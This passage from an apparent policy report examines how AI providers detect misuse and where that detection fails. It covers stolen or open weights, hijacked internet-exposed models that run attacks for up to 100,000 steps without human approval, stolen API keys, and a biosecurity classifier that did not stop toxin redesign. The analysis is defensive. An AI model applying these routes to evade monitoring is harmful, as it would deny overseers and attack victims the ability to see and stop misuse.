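Investigators also have to review a lot of legitimate work to find misuse. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts in biology, most of them ordinary civilian science. It did not name the scientists in the five biology cases it published, because they may have meant no harm and naming them could endanger them.

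A provider can limit the intrusion by deleting records after a fixed period and letting staff open only flagged accounts. But a short period makes slow projects harder to recognise. One of the scientists, who was planning experiments on bird flu, exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. A provider that kept records for seven days would have seen only a small part of that work at any one time.

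If AI providers knew who their users were, they would have less need to guess at their intentions. In two of the biology cases, Anthropic's classifier, built to keep novices from making known weapons, did little to hinder researchers redesigning toxins. The same research could lead to a painkiller or a poison. Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its most advanced biological abilities only through programmes for trusted users. These work much like a DNA company's customer checks and require users to give up their anonymity.

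### Detection needs private weights

Misuse detection by a provider works only while the model runs on servers that the provider controls. If someone steals the weights, or the developer publishes them, other people can permanently run the model where the provider's investigators can't monitor its use.

Better detection makes weight security more valuable. Suppose 100 people try to misuse a hosted model and the provider stops 60 of them in time. If the weights leak and all 100 switch to the stolen copy, the number who succeed rises from 40 to 100, assuming nothing else stops them. If the provider had been stopping 90, the number would rise from 10 to 100.

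An equally capable open-weight model from another company has the same effect as stolen weights. In Coogan and colleagues' border simulation, nearly every well-informed smuggler got through the last unmonitored crossing, and an open-weight model offers a similar gap to anyone who can run it.

Many attackers have not switched to open-weight models. The people behind the 832 accounts chose Claude although open-weight models were available throughout the year. Hosted models were more capable and easier to use, and some criminals are careless. As long as open models lag behind, attackers must give up some capability to avoid being monitored. The reports cannot show how many have already done so, because those attackers no longer appear in any provider's records.

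Weaker, open-weight models are now good enough for some serious attacks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, roughly matched Claude Opus 4.5 in the AI Security Institute's simulated network attack. The espionage group of September 2025 had only Claude models older than Opus 4.5, and most of its other tools were open source. A similar group could probably run such a campaign on its own computers today, and no AI company would be able to see it.

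There is some direct evidence of attackers using models outside a provider's control. Anthropic banned a Chinese military researcher who was using Claude to write software for suppressing air defences, with targets in Taiwan. The researcher had also connected the software to a model on an internal network, and Anthropic could not switch that model off.

Other attackers hijack other people's models. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an attack program that the security company Symantec discovered in the summer of 2026. The program looks for AI models that their owners have left open to the internet and uses them to plan and carry out break-ins, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The model's owner pays for the computing, and the attackers have no account for a provider to ban.

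Hijacked access is less of a problem when a provider hosts the model. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist used stolen keys to Claude to attack European political parties, media and think tanks for a month, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. Anthropic could still see the requests and eventually disrupted the campaign. If the activist had hijacked a company's private copy of an open-weight model, only that company could have noticed. Firms that rent out open-weight models could also notice misuse, though none stopped Epoch AI's browser experiment.

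### What others can still notice

Symantec found the hijacking program with a decoy, a server that pretended to be an unprotected AI model. A decoy largely avoids the problem of rare events because it has no real users, so almost anyone who contacts it deserves suspicion. Symantec's decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, and most were attempts to find models or test stolen keys. But a decoy detects only attackers who happen to contact it.

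The organisations under attack can watch their own networks. Anthropic says that none of the hacking operations in its September report depended on a wholly new technique. The attackers used stolen passwords, deceptive emails and unpatched flaws. A bank that notices an employee's account copying an entire customer database can cut off that account, whichever model the attacker is using. But it has to act quickly, because some of these attackers went from first access to full control or large-scale theft in two or three hours.

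Security companies can also detect an operation from the outside. In July 2026 Microsoft described how attackers were using hotel Wi-Fi to infect guests' devices, two months before Anthropic reported that a Russian espionage group had used Claude in such attacks. Publishing patterns can expose fake news sites. The 70 sites run by the French advertising agency once published almost identical articles within three minutes of one another.

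Police can trace criminals through ransom payments and mistakes. A data-theft gang member whom Anthropic banned had left his server's address exposed and was selling stolen card details through an online shop. An arrest stops a criminal from using any model, open or hosted, while a ban blocks access to only one. But police work is slow and rarely reaches hackers protected by their own government.

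Someone planning a biological attack leaves fewer traces for outsiders to find than a hacker does. After the attacker's questions to the model, the next sign may be an order for DNA. If the supplier misses that, the next sign may be an outbreak. Defenders therefore lose more in biology than in hacking when a provider can no longer monitor how a capable model is used.
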